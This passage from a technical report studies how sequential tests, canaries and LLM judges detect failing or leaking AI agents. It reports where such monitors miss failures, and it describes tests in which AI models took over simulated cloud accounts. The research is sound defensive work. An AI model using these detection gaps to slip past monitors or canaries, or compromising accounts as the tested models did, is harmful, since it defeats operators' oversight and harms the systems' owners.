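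An average run length of 100 tokens also allows frequent false alarms. The texts average about 120 tokens, so an accurate text would produce 1.2 false alarms on average. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of accurate texts requires a rate near one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of about 12 tokens instead of 5.9, and it has already proved too optimistic by half. The average hallucinated passage is only about 11 tokens long, so many would end before the alarm.

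The 1.3-token bound is approximate. It assumes independent tokens and a simple bell-curve model of the measurements, and estimating the evidence another way gives 1.6 tokens. The bound also holds only in the limit of long run lengths, and 100 isn't long. But none of this comes close to explaining the missed onsets.

### CUSUM on an agent's steps

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors agents for failures such as getting stuck in a loop, drifting from the task or accepting corrupted data. Each observation is one step of the agent's work, described by the text it produced, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as which tool it called. The null hypothesis is that the steps resemble those of healthy runs. Because the monitor learns only from healthy runs, the alternative is just that the steps no longer resemble them.

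A small network predicts the next step, and the monitor measures the prediction error. A separate CUSUM for each kind of data adds up unusual errors, and the monitor raises an alarm when any CUSUM crosses the threshold. Averaging all the data together could hide a change in one kind. Dubey records the highest total in each of a set of healthy runs and sets the threshold so that 95% of these totals fall below it. The controlled error is therefore the share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm, and delay is the number of steps between the start of the failure and the alarm.

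Dubey gives no theoretical bound on the delay. Lorden's formula depends on how much evidence a faulty agent produces per step, which can't be calculated without a model of faulty behaviour.

The study used 2,823 runs with three local models and one commercial model. Detection depended heavily on the type of failure. Across nine collections of real runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, an error that can leave the agent's behaviour looking normal.

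Accumulating evidence also takes time. On 1,002 deliberately caused failures, the monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the failures than a detector without memory when at most three steps remained after the failure began. With nine or more steps left, the difference was 40 points. In a collection from another research group, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. There the monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, which is no better than raising alarms at random. It caught 51% of the 53 failures with at least nine steps left.

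Canaries have the same problem if one hit isn't enough to raise an alarm. An agent that leaks a key in the last reply of a job won't produce a second hit in that job, so the operator has to either carry the evidence over to the next job or let a single hit raise the alarm.

The thresholds also failed to transfer between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its ability to tell good runs from bad. Even on matching data, the monitor raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs (11 of 63) in one comparison, above the 5% target used elsewhere in the study.

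### Checks with a computable answer

In the same comparison, Dubey tried simple programs that check the agent's work directly. One uses the tool results to recalculate a total that the agent reported. Another checks that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures. On 120 later runs, the unchanged programs caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms.

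These checks resemble known-answer probes, but they use the agent's real task instead of an extra question. This avoids the main drawback of easy probes, because the check covers the work in which the failure occurs. The checks work only for tasks whose answer a program can calculate, and the tasks in this study suited them well.

A third program checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool could have produced. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted data. It raised 215 of 218 alarms within one step of the corruption. It also caught 44% of loops, but none of the other failures that Dubey caused deliberately.

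Suppose an operator treats each run as one observation and wants a single hit from this check to justify an alarm at any point in an SPRT, with alpha at 1% and beta at 5%. By the rule worked out earlier, a hit must be at least 1,881 times as likely on a faulty agent as on a healthy one. With p1 at 46%, p0 must be below about 1 in 4,100. Zero alarms in 1,825 runs can't establish that, since the rule of three gives an upper limit for p0 of about 1 in 600. Establishing it would take roughly 12,000 healthy runs without an alarm.

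Dubey also tested what to do after an alarm. In 55 failed runs, software rolled the agent back to an earlier step and let it try again. A plain retry succeeded 16% of the time, so a clean second run is poor evidence that a fault has gone away. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, raised the success rate to 45%.

### A second model as the detector

An operator can ask a second language model, instead of a program, to judge the agent's work. When planning how often to call such a judge, Dubey first assumed that it would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. In a test on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With these measured rates, the monitor and judge together recovered 43% of the detections that a judge on every step would make, rather than the 82% that the assumed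 rates had suggested.

If judgements were independent, an SPRT with the usual targets would need an average of at least 1.3 judgements to detect a faulty agent at the assumed rates, and at least 4.4 at the measured rates. At the measured rates, a flag adds 2.36 to the total and a clean judgement subtracts 0.74, so detection takes at least two flags.

The judge's detection rate varied widely around its average, depending on the type of failure. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted data. With the measured rates, the SPRT's total rises on average only if the judge flags more than 24% of observations. An agent with corrupted data would be flagged less often than that, so the test would usually clear it. More judgements would make a wrong clearance more likely, because the judge would keep missing the same kind of failure. The CUSUM monitor caught every corrupted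 case in that collection, so combining the two is better than running the judge again.

The monitor is also faster than a judge, which requires a full call to a language model each time. The monitor took about 0.2 milliseconds per step, plus 0.7 milliseconds to prepare the data.

### Combining evidence from several runs

E-valuator and Dubey's monitor start afresh with every run. An operator can test whether the agent itself has become less reliable by using the alarms as observations in a second test. The second test can be strict even if the first is loose, but it needs many runs.

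On HotpotQA, E-valuator flags 31% of good runs and 78% of failed ones. If a healthy agent failed on 20% of its tasks and a faulty one on 60% (both figures are invented), E-valuator would flag about 40% of the healthy agent's runs and 59% of the faulty agent's. If runs are independent, an SPRT on these flags with alpha at 1% and beta at 5% would need at least 58 runs on average to detect the faulty agent. It would need about nine if the faulty agent failed every run and the healthy agent succeeded on every run.

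Pooling evidence across accounts works the same way when one attacker spreads an attack over several of them. The group can provide enough evidence to detect the attack even if no single account does. But the operator needs some reason to group those accounts, because pooling a few bad accounts with many innocent ones dilutes the evidence, as in the earlier example of one faulty agent among 50.

### Canary hits in an SPRT

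None of these five studies applies an SPRT to canary hits from a language-model agent, so estimates of how the combination would perform rest on theory and on separate measurements of hit rates.

Chauhan and Revankar's text detector fired on 30% of attack prompts, and their test on benign prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate (p0) of up to 0.3%. With p0 at 0.3%, if every prompt from a suspect source were an attack, a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) with the usual error targets would need at least 3.7 prompts on average to raise the alarm. If only one prompt in 100 were an attack, the detector would fire on about 0.6% of prompts, twice the false-alarm rate, and the test would need at least 3,700 prompts on average, about 37 of them attacks.

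A lower p0 makes detection much faster in the second case. At a p0 of 1 in 100,000, the first hit would usually be enough to raise an alarm, and it would come after about 330 prompts on average. The same detector could therefore need hundreds or thousands of prompts to raise an alarm, depending on its false-alarm rate, which 1,000 benign prompts are too few to estimate precisely.

These calculations also assume that hits are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A direct test would have to record the order of hits within each session, vary when the failure starts, and use several kinds of attack.

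The experiment would also need many healthy sessions. To show with 95% confidence that alpha is below 1%, an experimenter has to run the complete test 300 times on a healthy agent without an alarm. With the canary from the SPRT example, which fires on 1% of healthy replies and takes an average of 42 replies to clear an agent, that comes to about 12,600 replies.

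## Observations from deployed systems

A busy service produces 12,600 replies in a day or two. Its traffic also includes real attackers and legitimate users with odd habits, who are hard to imitate in a laboratory. But nobody knows for certain which traffic is healthy.

### Port scans, an early use of the SPRT

An attacker may look for vulnerable servers by trying to connect to one address after another on a network, which is called port scanning. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used an SPRT to detect it. The observations are whether a remote computer's first attempt to connect to each address succeeds or fails. Scanners often fail because they don't know which addresses are in use. The test assumes that 80% of attempts succeed if the computer is benign and 20% if it is a scanner.

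A failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and a success divides it by 4. With targets of 1% for both alpha and beta, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test flags a computer once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it once its successes outnumber its failures by four.

Jung and colleagues ran the test on 24-hour recordings of traffic at two research laboratories. The larger, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), received 15.6 million connections from about 191,000 remote computers. These are the results for LBL, leaving out computers that contacted fewer than four addresses:

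| Remote computers | Number | Flagged | Average addresses tried before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners already flagged by LBL's own system | 122 | 122 | 4.0 |
| Known web worms | 32 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Computers that tried forbidden ports | 13,257 | 13,059 | 4.0 |
| Other suspected scanners | 692 | 659 | 4.1 |
| Presumed benign | 2,811 | 33 | 8.1 |

At the smaller laboratory, the test caught all 7 known scanners and flagged none of 96 presumed benign computers.

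An alarm requires at least four attempts. The average was close to four because scanners at LBL hardly ever found a working server. If 20% of their attempts had succeeded, the rate assumed in the test, the average would have been about 6.6.

The false-alarm rate at LBL was 1.2%. It would have been 0.4% if every benign computer had succeeded on exactly 80% of independent attempts, and most succeeded much more often. But 29 of the 33 false alarms came from web crawlers and from proxies, which relay traffic for many users, and both often fail for legitimate reasons. A small group like this can cause most of the false alarms without being visible in an average p0.

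These error rates are probably too favourable. Jung and colleagues had no independent list of scanners, so they classed the unidentified computers by the share of addresses on which their connection attempts failed, with a cutoff of 80%. The test also relies on failed attempts, so they call their argument "nearly circular".

Under the study's own classification, 99.8% of the alarms at LBL were genuine. The share was this high largely because scanners outnumbered benign computers five to one among those tested, and it would be far lower where attackers are rare.

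The test also flagged nearly 14,000 computers as scanners in a day, compared with 122 for LBL's existing system, Bro, which counted the addresses each computer tried. LBL automatically blocked the scanners that Bro found, but its blocking mechanism could not handle thousands of blocks a day.

Bro later included the sequential test. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) evaluated the test on newer traffic from two networks. Between 19% and 50% of the computers it flagged were false alarms. Many services now ran on machines that people switched off or took elsewhere, so legitimate connection attempts failed more often. If the success rate of benign computers' connection attempts falls from 80% to 60%, the chance of wrongly flagging one of these computers rises from 0.4% to about 16%.

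Alsaleh and van Oorschot changed the test to ignore failed connections to services that had recently been available. This removed 77% of the false alarms on one network and 29% on the other. An operator using canaries can expect similar changes in p0 when an agent gets new tools or users, and should then measure it again.

A test that needs few observations can still take a long time to reach a decision. As described, Bro's version waits at least five minutes before it counts a failure if an address doesn't answer at all. A scanner that tries ten addresses a second can reach 3,000 in that time, even though the test needs only four failures.

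### Release canaries at Netflix

Netflix first gives each new version of its software to a random group of users, while a control group keeps the old version. This kind of test, called a release canary, compares two versions of a program but does not detect leaked secrets. If both versions of an agent leaked passwords equally often, the comparison would show no difference.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix kept rerunning ordinary significance tests during a release, hoping to catch faults early. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. Each rerun raises the overall chance, because random fluctuations have another opportunity to cross the threshold. A team that stops at the first crossing never sees the later data that might have reversed the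 result.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 comparisons and another in 57. The researchers' sequential test raised none, so its false-alarm rate in this setting is probably below 3%.

Netflix monitors how long a title takes to start playing, among other measurements. For each version, the sequential test estimates the share of plays that start within any given time, with a margin of error. The margins are wide enough to hold throughout the test with a chosen probability, such as 99%, however often someone checks the results. The test raises an alarm if the two versions' margins don't overlap for any length of time to start playing. It can therefore detect a change that makes a few users wait much longer but leaves the average the same.

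Because its margins are wider, the sequential test needs about three times as many plays as a test with a single look at the data to reach the same precision, based on the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give.

In one release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. The median wait had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

### Counting events

Netflix also monitors successful starts, because a title that never starts has no start delay to measure. Each device sends a message when a title begins to play, and the test compares the two groups by the time between messages. If the new version fails on some devices, the time between its messages grows.

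In one incident, a bug stopped playback on several devices. A sequential test with a false-alarm limit of 1% detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that the earlier method, which used ordinary tests, would have taken at least 30 minutes to detect the bug.

The test on gaps assumes that traffic stays steady, which is reasonable over a few seconds but not from morning to evening. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) avoids this assumption by using only the group each message comes from. If the groups are the same size and the versions work equally well, the next message is equally likely to come from either group, whether traffic is heavy or light.

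At an unnamed streaming company, this method reportedly took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. If those devices stopped sending messages altogether, the new version would produce only 29% of the messages instead of 50%. Even a test designed in advance for this exact figure would need about 50 messages on average, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. A service with several hundred starts a second produces that many in a fraction of a second.

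A sequential test on counts can also raise too many false alarms if one user contributes several observations. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* describes a small simulation in which standard sequential tests did this. Replies from the same agent session cause the same problem.

### Deciding that a difference is harmless

If two versions are identical, a test that stops only when it finds a difference may run forever. Data cannot prove that the difference is exactly zero, so Lindon and colleagues let the developer choose a tolerance. The test stops with a pass once there is enough evidence that the difference is smaller than the tolerance everywhere.

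For starting times, a tolerance of 5 percentage points means that, for any waiting time, the shares of plays that start within it differ by less than 5 points between the two versions. By the paper's formula, with 99% confidence and equal groups, the test reaches a decision within about 58,000 plays per version. A tolerance of 1 point raises this limit to about 1.5 million. A stricter tolerance therefore exposes many more users to the new version before it passes.

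This rule does the same job as the clearance threshold in an SPRT and, like it, offers no protection against faults that appear later.

### Current practice

Lindon writes in *ERCIM News* (2026) that a single release canary may now monitor hundreds of measurements. If 300 independent measurements each had a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless release would set off at least one alarm 95% of the time.

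Lindon recommends combining e-processes with e-BH, a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The procedure works even if the measurements depend on each other. With 300 measurements and a limit of 5%, a single alarm needs an evidence value of at least 6,000, which is 300 divided by 0.05. If ten measurements raise alarms together, each needs only 600. An operator who monitors hundreds of agents, each with its own canary, could use the same procedure.

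Lindon also describes how an AI agent could investigate a failed release. It would read the code changes, guess which one caused the fault, alter it and run another release canary. An agent that repeats this many times may stop at the first result that looks good by chance, which is the same error an impatient developer can make. The false-alarm limit then has to cover the whole series of experiments.

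### Planted credentials and AI attackers

Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises tests by Tracebit, which sells canaries. Ten AI models made 951 attempts to take over a simulated Amazon cloud account. According to Tracebit, the models took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary gave a warning before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came 8 minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

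The 95.9% detection rate covers only the successful attacks, not all 951 runs. It also comes from ten models in a controlled environment, where many runs may have followed similar paths. Every run was an attack, so the test could not measure how often legitimate staff or software would touch the canaries.

With a median lead of 8 minutes, half of the warnings gave less time than that. A team that takes 15 minutes to read an alarm and disable an account would usually be too late, so the benefit depends on an automatic response or very fast staff.

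Brucato also says that telling a model there might be decoys can greatly reduce the number of full compromises. If an attacker gives up for that reason, the canaries may have prevented the attack without recording a hit, and hit records would then understate their value.

By contrast, hrbrmstr and Dragos reported real thefts from production systems. In hrbrmstr's case, the thief forged the names of AI companies' crawlers, so those names don't show that an AI agent took the credentials. In the Dragos case, the use of a fake secret shows that it leaked, but not whether a person or an agent used it.

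Neither report gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other thefts occurred. Tracebit's tests have a known number of attacks but, unlike the live reports, no real attackers.

### What operational records leave out

An alarm log doesn't record the leaks that a canary missed, so twelve genuine alarms in a year could mean that it caught all of 12 leaks or a tenth of 120.

In a comparison using records from LBL that left out worms and forbidden ports, Bro flagged 121 scanners and raised no false alarms. Jung and colleagues' fuller classification identified 813 suspected scanners, which means Bro caught only about 15% of them. That classification was imperfect, so the true figure could differ, but Bro's own log contained no sign of the other 692.

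Leaving out missed failures also makes the average delay look too short. If six leaks triggered an alarm after ten replies each, and four others have continued for 1,000 replies without one, the average delay in the alarm log is ten replies. The average across all ten leaks is already 406 replies and still rising.

Operators often don't know when a leak began. A release canary avoids this problem because users receive the new version at a recorded time.

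False alarms are hard to count unless someone investigates every alarm. LBL learned of wrongly blocked computers mainly through complaints to its help desk, so a visitor who gave up without complaining was not counted. If a team investigates only its most suspicious alarms, the share it finds to be genuine will be higher than the share among all alarms.

Published accounts are also biased towards successes, because a company has more reason to describe a bug it caught in 11 seconds than one it missed for a day, and a vendor has even more reason to do so. Netflix's incidents show that fast detection is possible, but a few selected successes can't show how often it happens.

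### Records that would allow estimates

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording more than alarms:

| Quantity | Records needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | The number of observations checked, every alarm, and the findings for all alarms or a random sample of them |
| Detection power | Every failure found by any means, including those that triggered no alarm |
| Detection delay | When each failure began, when the alarm came and, if there was none, how long monitoring had continued |

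The log should also record when each canary was in place, since an agent can't trigger a deleted one. It should include the time and session number of every hit, even those that didn't raise an alarm, so that the operator can see whether hits cluster.

Suppose a log of one million replies, which investigators are confident came from healthy agents, contains three false alarms. The estimated average run length is about 333,000 replies. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from about 114,000 to 1.6 million replies. Three alarms therefore rule out an average run length of 10,000 but can't distinguish 200,000 from a million.

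The operator can estimate a canary's power by checking how many of the leaks found by other means it also detected. If audits and customer reports reveal 40 leaks in a year and the canary fired on 20 of them, its power is about 50%. This assumes the 40 leaks are typical. If audits mostly find large, careless leaks that a canary also catches easily, the true figure is lower.

In a drill, the operator knows how many failures occurred and when each one started. An operator could cause a harmless leak at a random time each week, without telling the people who handle alarms. If the canary caught 47 of 52 leaks in a year, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. The operator could also measure how long staff took to respond. To keep the estimate relevant, the operator would need to vary the drills and add new kinds of leak as real incidents reveal them.
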